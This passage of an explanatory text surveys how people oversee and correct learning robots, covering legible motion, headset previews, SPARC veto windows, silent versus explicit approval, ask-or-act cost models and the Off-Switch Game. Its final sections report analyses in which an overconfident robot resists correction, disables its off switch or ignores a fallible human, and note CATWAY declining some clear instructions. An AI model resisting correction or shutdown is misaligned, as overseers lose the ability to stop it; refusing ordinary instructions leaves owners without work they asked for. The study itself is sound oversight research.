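T is the duration of the whole movement, and P is the probability that a sensible observer would give to the true goal at time *t*. The factor T − *t* gives more weight to early clarity, so the first half of the movement counts for three-quarters of the score. To find P, the program calculates how much the path so far lengthens the route to each possible goal. Suppose the cleaning robot is equally likely to be heading for the dirt or its charging dock. If the path so far adds 1 unit to the shortest route to the dirt and 2 units to the shortest route to the dock, the probability that the robot is heading for the dirt is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 73%.

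People read such movements well in simple scenes. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied software that guesses which object a person is steering towards and helps them reach it. In a simulation with 20 people and two objects close together, they paused each trial halfway and asked which object the software had chosen. With ordinary motion, people were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. With legible motion, they were right 96% or 99% of the time, depending on its strength.

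Fifteen other people then used a real robot arm. Legible motion reduced their steering effort by 27% but lengthened the average trial from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the software is confident but wrong, which is when a trainer most needs to understand it. They warn that the robot might then be harder to overrule, because it would steer more firmly towards the wrong object.

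Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that recognizing the goal is only part of the trainer's job. In their study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm onto a better path whenever they liked. The arm was on course to fail in 75% of its attempts for some people and 25% for others. Its motion was legible, efficient or deliberately misleading.

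The type of movement had no significant effect on how well people judged when to correct the arm. Its record had a clear effect:

| | Arm that usually failed | Arm that usually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

With legible or efficient motion, people also let the bad arm finish about 95% of its path before correcting it, compared with about 85% for the good one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the bad arm the benefit of the doubt and held the good one to a higher standard. The ideal observer in the 1987 model of reaction time would have been quicker to stop the bad arm. The study had only ten people for each combination of record and movement, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from legibility. But it suggests that a trainer who can see a mistake coming may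 still wait to see whether the robot recovers.

The robot also has to show the right intention. The cleaning robot ends up at the dirt whether or not it drives round the vase, so showing its destination doesn't help the trainer judge whether it will avoid the vase. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied a similar problem in which a person meets a robot head-on in a hallway and needs to know on which side it will pass. The 45 participants in their first study walked more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination, particularly if it kept updating the passing-side signal. In a second study, also of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot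 didn't consistently improve. Participants only had to get past the robot, and judging its plan may take more attention.

### Previews of the path

A headset can draw the robot's planned path over the real room. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test of this, reported in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*. They asked 32 people to judge whether 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table. Participants did this in three ways: watching the real arm with a stop button in hand, viewing the plan on a monitor, and viewing it through a headset as a trail of virtual arms.

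| Method | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Watching the arm, with a stop button | 60% |
| Plan on a monitor | 66% |
| Plan in a headset | 76% |

Everyone watched the real arm first, so practice may have helped with the other two methods. But practice can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor was not significantly better than watching, and half the participants used it last. People also decided faster with the headset, averaging about 4.5 seconds compared with about 12 at the monitor, but they still misjudged one movement in four. The study is still a standard reference for such previews, and *ROS2MR* (2026), which describes new software for them, cites it.

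In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people who worked alongside a robot collided with it less often when a headset showed its intentions, but they finished no faster. *ReachVox* (2025) tried a trail of see-through robot poses like Rosen's in a pilot with six people. The trail helped people judge how much space the robot would take up, but it also hid the objects they were working on, so the researchers left it out of their main study.

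In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the robot keeps moving while the operator checks its plan, whereas Rosen's arm stood still. A headset shows the operator the path of the gripper's two fingertips for the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger to take over.

That is not much time, and the plan can change. The policy makes a new plan every half second, so the robot performs only the first third of each plan and discards the rest. A mistake at the end of one preview may be gone from the next. A new mistake can also appear in the half second that the robot is about to perform. Even the average person in Sugimoto's experiment, who took 0.53 seconds to respond, would then be too late.

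Jiang and colleagues' method is similar to what Knox and colleagues proposed in that the robot learns from plans it never carried out. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps proposing movements from the robot's current position. The program pairs each rejected proposal with what the robot did instead, and trains the policy to favour the second over the first. After five episodes of correction, average success on real tasks rose to 70.3% for one type of policy and 76.9% for another. A comparison method, in which operators watched the robot without a headset and the policy only copied their corrections, reached 44.0% and 57.8%.

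The preview alone doesn't explain the gain. When the policy only copied the corrections, success with and without the preview was as follows:

| Task | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% |
| Cooking a carrot | 24% | 28% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so one attempt changes it by 4 percentage points, and only the lemon task shows much of a difference. When the program also learned from the rejected proposals, corrections made with the preview led to better results on all four tasks, for example 68% against 36% on the towel task. These figures measure how well the robot performed after training, not how many mistakes the operators caught in time or whether the preview prevented any damage.

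### What a preview leaves out

A preview of the planned motion shows where the robot would go, but the trainer still has to imagine what will happen when it gets there. The fingertip path in Jiang's headset could miss a vase that the robot's elbow is about to hit. A preview of the whole arm, like Rosen's, would show the elbow, but not that a cup is full, that a box will slip out of the gripper or that the vase will tip over at a light touch. Rosen's participants had to judge only whether an arm would touch stationary blocks, and they found even that difficult.

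A *world model*, a program that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after a given series of actions, could in principle show the trainer the consequences too. *PiL-World* (2026) feeds such predictions back to a policy, so that researchers can evaluate the policy with less testing on a real robot. In examples from *DREAMSTEER* (2026), the model receives the movement of a robot flipping a switch and predicts pictures of the light going on or off. A trainer who saw a vase fall over in such a picture could stop the robot before it moved.

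But the model must have learned that vases can fall over. Much robot training data consists of successful attempts, because those are what a policy should copy. *WALL-SS* (2026) warns that a model trained only on successes learns little about failure, and may predict that the task is still going well after a miss, a collision or a drop. Its preview would then be least reliable for the failures a trainer most needs to see.

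The remedy in *WALL-SS* is to record failures as well. After the robot makes a mistake, the operators return it to roughly where it was just before, and one of them steers it through the correct movement. This works for a missed grasp but is less practical when the robot breaks something, such as a vase, because someone has to replace the object each time.

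## What happens when every action is put to the trainer first?

Knox and colleagues' robot could announce "forward", receive an objection and drive forward anyway. In SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies), the robot also shows what it is about to do, but the trainer can make it do something else.

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, compare the method to predictive text on a phone. The phone suggests a word, the writer accepts it or picks another, and the software learns from the choice. They had in mind robots for therapy and help at home, where the therapist or user knows how the robot should behave but can't program it, and where one bad action could hurt or upset somebody.

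### How SPARC works

Senft and colleagues tested the method in a rebuilt version of Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game. At each step:

1. The program picks the action with the highest estimated value in the current state.
2. Sophie looks at the object or place that the action involves.
3. The program waits two seconds for the trainer to click on a different object or place.
4. If the trainer clicks, Sophie performs the action that the click stands for, which earns a reward of 0.5. If the trainer does nothing, Sophie performs her own choice, which earns 0.25.
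5. The program updates its estimate for the action that Sophie performed.

The two seconds are a *veto window*, a fixed delay after the robot announces an action, during which the trainer can replace it. Silence counts as approval. The program sets the reward based on whether the trainer clicked, so the trainer never sends one. It doesn't penalize the action that the trainer replaced, so the estimate for that action doesn't change.

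The update is a variation on the Q-learning formula:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Ordinary Q-learning uses the best estimate in the next state, so the value of a finished cake gradually spreads back to the earlier steps. SPARC's version uses the best estimate in the state Sophie is leaving, so no value spreads back and everything she learns comes from the trainer's clicks and silences. Senft and colleagues chose this to be sure that any learning was due to the teaching. They expect ordinary Q-learning would do better.

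The paper doesn't give values for α and γ, so this example assumes 0.3 and 0.75, the settings of the original game. Suppose Sophie is at the shelf, all her estimates are zero, and she looks at the spoon. The trainer clicks on the bowl. The estimate for picking up the bowl becomes

0 + 0.3 × [0.5 + 0.75 × 0 − 0] = 0.15

The next time Sophie is in that state, the bowl has the highest estimate, so she looks at the bowl. The trainer lets her go ahead, and the estimate rises again:

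0.15 + 0.3 × [0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 − 0.15] = 0.21

One click has taught her what to do there, and from then on the trainer can leave her alone at that step.

### Comparison with rewards after the action

Forty people, most of whom knew little about robots or machine learning, taught Sophie both with SPARC and with interactive reinforcement learning, the method that Thomaz and Breazeal developed from the original game. In that method, the trainer uses a slider to reward or punish what Sophie has just done, and after a punishment she tries to undo it. The trainer can also click on an object in front of her to steer her next action towards it. But the trainer can't choose every action and can't, for example, make Sophie walk to the table by clicking.

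Everyone received the recipe in advance. Each person had three sessions with one method and then three with the other, and half started with SPARC. In each session they trained Sophie for up to 25 minutes, then watched her try to bake the cake alone. Her score was the number of steps she completed, out of six.

Sophie scored higher with SPARC in every comparison, whichever method people used first. Only five of the 40 people taught her the whole recipe by rewarding her. With SPARC, 79 of the 120 sessions ended with a finished cake.

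People also spent less time teaching with SPARC. The median times, in minutes, were:

| Method | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, used first | 16.3 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| SPARC, used first | 9.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Rewards, used second | 9.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| SPARC, used second | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

People got faster with both SPARC and rewards. Sophie's scores did not drop with SPARC, but they stayed low with rewards, where Senft and colleagues suspect that some people had lost the motivation to continue.

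Some mistakes end the game, such as putting the spoon in the oven. Sophie made fewer of these with SPARC in every session, and in the last SPARC session more than half of the participants taught her the whole task without any. Participants also found SPARC less tiring. On NASA's Task Load Index, which averages ratings of factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration, the first method people used scored an average of 12.9 if it was rewards and 8.95 if it was SPARC. The second method averaged 13.9 for rewards and 7.44 for SPARC.

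Thirty-eight of the 40 participants preferred the SPARC robot. Half of the 40 mentioned control or commands when explaining their choice, although they weren't asked about either. Ten people found the reward method more natural, for reasons such as "People learn from their mistakes faster".

These large differences don't show how much of the benefit came from asking the trainer first. People using SPARC could also command any action, and they never had to remember to reward a good one. Senft and colleagues think people failed with the other method largely because their rewards were inconsistent. In Thomaz and Breazeal's study, whose participants knew more about machine learning, only one person in 13 failed. The changed update formula probably also hurt the reward method more than SPARC, which automatically rewards every step. With the reward method, a trainer who forgot to reward an early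 step could no longer count on the finished cake to make up for it. A fairer test of the veto window would give two groups the same commands and automatic rewards, and have the robot announce its actions to only one of them.

An expert also used each method five times, following the best possible strategy:

| | Rewards | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Average teaching time | 4.5 minutes | 0.60 minutes |
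| Average number of failures during teaching | 3.2 | 0 |
| Score afterwards | 6 out of 6 | 6 out of 6 |

The expert was one of the authors, so these runs show what perfect teaching can achieve, and a therapist may do much worse. Even a perfect teacher can't prevent every failure with rewards, because Sophie sometimes chooses a bad action that the teacher can't stop.

But Sophie is a simulated robot. Nothing in her kitchen changes while the trainer is thinking, and her actions always work. A real robot might drop a bowl even after the trainer approved picking it up.

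Senft and colleagues argue that Sophie did more than replay the trainer's clicks, because a recording would repeat every detour in the lesson, while the learned policy leaves out the loops and can continue from any point the lesson reached. Fifteen of the 40 trainers also let her complete the whole task without any commands before they started the test.

### A robot tutor in two schools

Before working with children, Senft's group had tried SPARC only in simulation and with a second robot playing the part of a person. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tested it with 75 children aged 8 to 10 at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child sat at a large touchscreen opposite a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and played a game about food webs in which they had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to things they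 could eat. The robot could help in 655 ways, such as moving the mouse closer to the wheat, pointing something out, repeating the rules or encouraging the child.

The children were in three groups of 25. In the first group, the robot gave only the initial instructions. In the second, the same teacher supervised the robot in every session, using a tablet out of the child's sight. In the third, the robot worked alone, using the policy it had learned from the supervised sessions. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who didn't know what the study was testing or how the learning program worked, though she later became one of the paper's authors.

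The program described each situation with 210 numbers, which allow too many combinations for a table of Q-values like Sophie's, so it stored examples instead. Whenever the teacher chose an action, she also marked on the tablet which features of the game had mattered, so that the program could ignore the rest. The program looked for stored examples that resembled the current situation in those features, and proposed an action that had earned a good reward in one of them. The robot carried out the proposal after a short delay unless the teacher cancelled it. The program stored accepted proposals with a reward of +1 and refused ones with −1, so the teacher, unlike Sophie's trainers, could teach it by refusing an action.

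The supervised sessions took a little over three hours. Working alone afterwards, the robot used only actions that the teacher had demonstrated. Its timing for each kind of action, measured from the last time the child had fed an animal, was similar to the teacher's. But of the five kinds of action that came up regularly, it used four significantly more or less often than the teacher had.

Children in both of these groups discovered more correct pairs of animal and food than children with the passive robot. Senft (2018) reports a 10 to 30% improvement in the game measures in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*. The robot's help made no difference to what the children learned about food webs. On a scale where 1 means a child learned everything they didn't know at the start, the average gain was 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the autonomous one and 0.12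 with the passive one.

The study therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that a robot can learn much of one person's way of helping while that person stays in control of it. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a handwritten policy, or even a random one, might have helped the children just as much. The robot also did nothing physically difficult. To "move" an animal, it pointed at the screen and the software moved the picture.

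To make the robot autonomous, the researchers replaced the tablet with a program that accepted every proposal after a short delay. A teacher who never responded to the proposals would have had the same effect.

### Why the teacher kept refusing good suggestions

The number of suggestions the teacher accepted, the number she refused and the number of actions she started herself all stayed roughly level from the first child to the twenty-fifth. If the robot was learning, she should have accepted more suggestions over time, refused fewer and started fewer actions herself. In the group's earlier experiment, which used a robot in place of the child, the trainer's workload did fall.

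The teacher's diary helps explain this. In the first few sessions she concentrated on making the robot behave properly and gave little attention to its suggestions. In session 3 she wrote, "I'm skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". From about session 4 she looked at the suggestions more but gave them little credit, and she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about session 12 she began to trust it, but in session 13 she noticed that it "was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them". Even when she found the robot easy to control, she tended to refuse valid suggestions.

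Senft and colleagues conclude that the robot made suggestions too often, sometimes leaving the teacher no time to judge them properly. In one logged minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight suggestions. The teacher confirmed two, replaced two with actions of her own and answered four with "wait". She also started one action unprompted. Meanwhile, she had to follow the child, who was moving animals every second or two.

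The trainer's habit of refusing suggestions probably affected the learning as well. Each time she skipped a good suggestion, the program stored it as bad, so it learned partly from her opinion of the suggestion and partly from how busy she was. The number of suggestions a trainer accepts is therefore a poor measure of how good they are.

The teacher said her workload had fallen, and by the later sessions she could type notes on a laptop while glancing at the tablet. Senft and colleagues treat the note-taking as support for what she said. That is reasonable, but it could also be a warning sign in a system where an action goes ahead unless the teacher rejects it. She was also only one person, and someone more relaxed might have accepted more suggestions from the start, including some bad ones.

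Winkle describes a later project in which a fitness instructor took the same role for much longer. Over 151 training sessions in a university gym, the instructor trained a robot coach while it guided people through an NHS running programme. The instructor could start the robot's actions and respond to the ones it suggested. A trainer who has had that much practice and already knows the job well is a better model of how people might use such a robot in everyday life than a student in her first week with it.

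### Silent and explicit approval

A trainer using SPARC may let an action go ahead because they agree with it, or because they looked away, misunderstood the robot's gaze or clicked too late. The program gives the same reward of 0.25 in every case, so, as Senft and colleagues acknowledge, it reinforces any mistake the trainer lets through. Sophie could even get stuck walking left and then right repeatedly, with the habit growing stronger each time until the trainer stepped in.

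Suppose, with the constants assumed earlier, that all the estimates are zero again and Sophie proposes the spoon while the trainer is looking away. The spoon's estimate rises to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. When the trainer next sees Sophie look at the spoon and clicks on the bowl, the bowl's estimate rises to 0.17, so one click is enough to correct the mistake. One click is still enough after two lapses. After three, the spoon is at 0.21 and one click raises the bowl only to 0.20, so Sophie proposes the spoon again and the trainer has to correct her a second time. However often the trainer looks away, the spoon's estimate can never rise above 1, and five clicks in a row would overcome even an estimate that high.

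In the game, a trainer who stops paying attention has to make a few extra clicks. A real robot performs the bad action during each lapse, and if it breaks a vase the first time, it hardly matters how quickly the trainer can correct the estimate.

The alternative is *explicit approval*, where the robot stays still until the trainer says yes. If the trainer looks away, the mouse battery dies or the wireless connection drops, the result is a delay instead of an accident. Under silent approval, a dead battery or lost connection would count as consent to everything. The drawback of explicit approval is that the trainer has to answer every time.

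Suppose a robot makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad. The trainer looks away 10% of the time and, when looking, lets through 5% of the bad ones.

| | Silent approval | Explicit approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions missed because the trainer was looking away | 5 | 0 |
| Bad actions that the trainer saw but let through | about 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Responses the trainer has to give | about 43 | 1,000 |

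Explicit approval prevents more than half of the bad actions that would otherwise get through, but the trainer has to respond about 23 times as often. Answering 950 harmless questions could also make the trainer careless. If the trainer started to say yes out of habit and let through 15% of the bad proposals instead of 5%, the robot would perform seven or eight bad actions, and explicit approval would lose its advantage. These numbers are invented, and neither of Senft's studies compared the two kinds of approval. But the teacher in Plymouth did fall into a habit of saying no without thinking, though no was the safer answer.

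A designer can also separate permission from learning. The robot could go ahead when the trainer is silent, but the program would leave its estimates unchanged, much as COACH treats silence as no feedback. In the kitchen this would lose little. A single click already puts the bowl ahead of everything else at the shelf, so Sophie would keep proposing it without any reward for silence. She would only be slower to remember good actions she had found by chance. The robot could still take a bad action when nobody was watching, but the silence would no longer make it more likely to repeat that action.

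The length of the veto window matters too. Sophie's two-second window is longer than the 1.42 seconds that slow responders took to stop an arm in Sugimoto's experiment, but those people only had to let go of a button. A SPARC trainer has to work out what the robot intends, judge whether it is a good idea, think of a better one and find it on the screen. In the logged minute from Plymouth, the teacher took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds to answer the robot's suggestions. She always said "wait" in under two seconds, but replacing a suggestion with a better one took her 2.8 seconds the first time and 6.1 the second. With a two-second window, the robot would have gone ahead both times before she had chosen.

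One minute is very little evidence, and a wrong "well done" from a tutor does no great harm. Still, that minute suggests that the window should be long enough for the slowest thing the trainer may need to do, or that the trainer should be able to say "wait" quickly and then take as long as they need. The tablet in Plymouth had a button for this, but Sophie's trainers could only replace one action with another.

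### How large an action can a trainer approve?

A two-second pause is reasonable before "pick up the cup" but far too long before each motor command. The TurtleBot that learned with COACH chose an action every 33 milliseconds, in which time a robot moving at 25 centimetres per second travels less than a centimetre. The following table shows how much waiting a two-second veto window would add to one minute of movement if the trainer never objected.

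| What the trainer approves | Questions | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Each motor command (33 milliseconds) | about 1,800 | 1 hour |
| Each short stretch of movement (half a second) | 120 | 4 minutes |
| Each named action, such as "pick up the cup" (5 seconds) | 12 | 24 seconds |
| The whole job, such as "clear the table" (1 minute) | 1 | 2 seconds |

A trainer couldn't judge individual motor commands, because it is almost impossible to tell from a single command where the robot is going. Some robots also couldn't stop to wait for an answer. For example, a two-legged robot would fall over if it stopped mid-stride.

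The newest learned policies produce stretches of action that last roughly half a second. The robot in Jiang and colleagues' headset system, for example, makes a new plan every half second without pausing for approval. If it paused for two seconds each time, it would take five times as long to do anything.

SPARC works at the level of named actions, and both studies depended on having a suitable set of them. Sophie could announce an action by gaze alone because each object stood for only one action in any given state. If she could have picked up the bowl gently or roughly, the trainer couldn't have known which from her gaze. The designer therefore has to divide the job into actions that people recognize and can judge from the announcement. In *LEADOR* (2021), a method for designing social robots, the expert who will teach the robot helps the designers decide what it should be able to perceive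 and do before starting to teach it on site.

Even Sophie's actions were smaller than some people expected. Participants would click on an object that took her two actions to use, assuming she could plan the steps in between. They were indicating a goal when the program needed guidance on the next action.

A robot that can plan could ask about a whole job at once. The cleaning robot might say, "I'll go round the left of the vase, clean up the dirt and return to the dock." The trainer then gives one answer instead of a dozen, and the plan shows what each step is for, which a single action would not. But the trainer has to find any mistake in the plan before the robot starts. If a job takes 20 actions and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of the plans will contain at least one bad action. It may be a small detail in the middle of a plan that otherwise looks fine. Two seconds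 would be far too short to check a whole plan. Rosen's participants needed about 4.5 seconds to judge a single arm movement in a headset, and they still got one in four wrong.

The larger the action, the more the robot decides for itself after the trainer has said yes. A trainer who approves "pick up the cup" hasn't approved how hard the gripper will squeeze. Approval of a route round the vase is based on the room as it was at that moment. If the cat then lies down on that route, the robot still has permission to drive there, unless it is programmed to stop and ask again when something changes.

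## When is it worth waiting for a human answer?

A question takes up the trainer's attention and delays the job, and the robot might have done the right thing without asking. But a wrong action can do far more harm than a question. To decide whether the robot should ask, a designer can compare the expected loss from asking with the expected loss from acting without an answer. The expected loss of each choice is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

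### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out when it is worth waiting for a human answer after a robot arm fails at a task, such as lifting a carton. The robot has a guess about what went wrong and a prepared repair for each possible cause. The repair for a weak grip, for example, is to squeeze harder and try again. The robot can act on its guess or ask a person one question first.

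The unit of cost is one retry, so the right repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over, and the right repair then costs another 1. A question costs 3 for the interruption. If *p* is the probability that the robot's guess is right, then

cost of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (10 + 1) = 11 − 10p

People don't always know the answer either. Pathak and Krishna assume that the person names the true cause 80% of the time, names a wrong one 5% of the time, and otherwise says something useless like "hard to say from here". After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own guess. So

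cost of asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) = 6 − 1.5p

| Robot's guess is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 7.0 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 80% of the time | 3.0 | 4.8 | Act |

The two costs are equal when 11 − 10p = 6 − 1.5p, which gives *p* = 5/8.5, or about 59%. The robot should ask when *p* is below that. The break-even point rises to 82% if a question costs 1 and falls to 24% if it costs 6. A question that costs 8 or more is never worth asking.

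The penalty of 10 for a wrong repair assumes that the robot can undo it. If a wrong repair would ruin the carton and the penalty were 100, the same formulas would give a break-even point of 91%. The break-even point never rises above about 94%, however bad the mistake, because this person gives one wrong answer for every 16 right ones, and a robot that does better than that is more reliable than the person it would ask. If a mistake would smash a vase, 94% may not be good enough, and the robot needs the option of leaving the vase alone.

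### Six models that ignored the price of a question

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Each model saw frames from a simulated robot arm's failed attempt, then either named a cause or asked a question. The prompt stated the penalties, and the penalty for asking ranged from 1 to 10. When the object had slipped out of the gripper, the models could name the cause only about a third of the time, so they should have asked when the penalty for asking was below about 5.3 and named a cause when it was higher.

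None of the models did this. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano always asked, however high the penalty for asking. InternVL3 asked slightly less often as the penalty rose, but still in 77% of cases. Llama asked in only 19 to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low, which wasted the equivalent of up to five retries per failure. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11 to 89% of cases depending on the prompt's wording, but its rate didn't change with the penalty.

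The answers were useful. After asking, four of the models named the right cause 70 to 81% of the time, roughly as often as the scripted person was right. However, that person used nearly the same words as the model's list of causes. When the answer was an observation, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. A trainer who answers in everyday language may therefore help some robots less than the formula implies.

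Sometimes the robot can check its sensors instead of asking a person. A small program trained on force readings from the arm's wrist and gripper identified the cause of 99% of the slips, compared with 55% for the best program trained on camera images. Pathak and Krishna assigned a penalty of 0.5 to checking these readings. Once the penalty for asking a question reached 6, checking the sensors became the best choice for four of the six models.

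These results come from simulation, with invented costs and about 35 test cases for each type of failure, and larger models may do better. Still, Pathak and Krishna's advice seems sound. They suggest staging some failures before the robot goes to work, measuring how often its guesses are right, and using that figure to program when it asks a human.

### Execute, ask or refuse

In that model the robot always attempts some repair in the end. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds the option of refusing, for robots that take spoken or written instructions. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible because the robot lacks something it needs, or unsafe. The designer gives each combination of response and instruction a cost:

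| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a person who insists might get the robot to carry it out. The program estimates the probability of each condition and picks the response with the lowest expected cost. With these numbers, it executes only if

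P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

Suppose the cleaning robot hears "move the vase", and the program estimates a 90% chance that the instruction is clear and a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The average penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for executing the instruction, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. It would go ahead without asking only if the probability of "clear" were above about 95%, and it would refuse only if the probability of "unsafe" were above 60%.

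Derner fitted the program to 432 household instructions, then tested it without further adjustment on other household instructions and in new settings. Three small language models supplied the estimates, each with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the average cost per instruction.

| Method | Household | Factory cell and delivery robot | Smart-home navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
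| Language model, told the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Language model, not told the costs | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

CATWAY needs more computing because it queries the language model eleven times per decision instead of once. It is also more cautious. In the household test, it executed only 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% for the model that wasn't given the costs. An owner who minds questions more than the values in Derner's table reflect would benefit less from it. Outside the household setting, simpler rules fitted to the same data did about as well.

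It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the language models on their own also carried out very few, with one in 852 decisions without the costs and four with them. The test also covered only decisions, so no robot moved, and a script wrote the human replies.

### The Off-Switch Game

So far the designer has decided when the robot should ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether a robot that makes its own calculations would have any reason to let a person stop it. In their game the robot tries to do what is most valuable to a human, but isn't sure what that is. It has three choices:

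- act at once, without giving the human a say
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it or switches the robot off

Suppose the cleaning robot could move the vase to clean under it. The owner would probably be pleased (+10, with probability 0.8), but the vase may have a cracked base that only the owner knows about (−20, with probability 0.2).

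| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Wait for an answer that is always right | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Wait for an answer that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−20) = 6.8 |

A perfect answer is worth 4 more than acting at once, because it prevents the one bad outcome without changing the good one. The less reliable answer is worth 2.8 more, so waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay and the interruption together reduce the value by less than 2.8.

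Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. A rational human allows the action exactly when its value *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the average of *U*, the value of acting, or 0, the value of not acting. It is strictly more than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains by waiting because the human knows something it doesn't, so it doesn't need a built-in tendency to obey.

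If the robot treats the human's answer as a random event, like a power cut, this reason to wait disappears. A coin toss that stopped half of all actions would reduce the value of moving the vase from 4 to 2. The robot also gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain about the vase.

### What if the human is wrong?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler shouldn't have an off switch, because the car is much better than the toddler at deciding what it should do.

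In the vase example, if the owner is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*. That is more than 4, the value of acting without asking, only if *e* is below one third. If the owner were wrong as often as Rosen's participants were about arm movements, waiting would be worth 3.9 with a plan shown on a monitor (34% wrong) and 5.1 with a headset (24% wrong). A better preview can therefore make a question worth asking.

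The original analysis assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the owner would wrongly stop the +10 action 12% of the time but wrongly allow the −20 one only 2% of the time. This is generous to people. A trainer who has looked away misses a disaster as easily as a trifle, and the teacher in Plymouth refused good suggestions out of habit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error. The robot may then do better to ignore the human, so the argument for waiting depends on who is answering and how well they can see the problem.

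### What if the robot is wrong about itself?

A robot can also make the wrong choice by calculating correctly from bad beliefs. Suppose it is 99% sure that the owner wants the vase moved, when only 80% confidence is justified. It calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and that waiting for an answer that is wrong 10% of the time is worth 8.9, so it acts. At 80% confidence, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Carey's general version of this objection, which is that a robot that starts with wrong beliefs about the human's values or rationality may resist correction even though its designers built it on the Off-Switch Game's principles.

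Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers must give the robot an accurate amount of uncertainty, because a robot with too much confidence is hard to correct and one with too little is useless. They don't show how to do this. They also acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, get the information it needs, and only then decide what to do. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the idea to tasks with many steps, in which the robot repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. There, how readily the robot asks depends on the rewards it has learned, so those rewards, rather than its uncertainty, have to be right.

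A simpler solution is not to let the robot decide whether to wait. Under explicit approval, it must wait for the trainer's answer however sure it is. The trainer will sometimes block a good action, but that is usually less harmful than letting the robot break a vase. The Off-Switch Game is then more useful to the designer, who can use it to decide which actions need approval.

### Actions that cannot be undone

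A robot in a home makes thousands of decisions, and small risks add up. If each decision has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that 1,000 decisions all avoid it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

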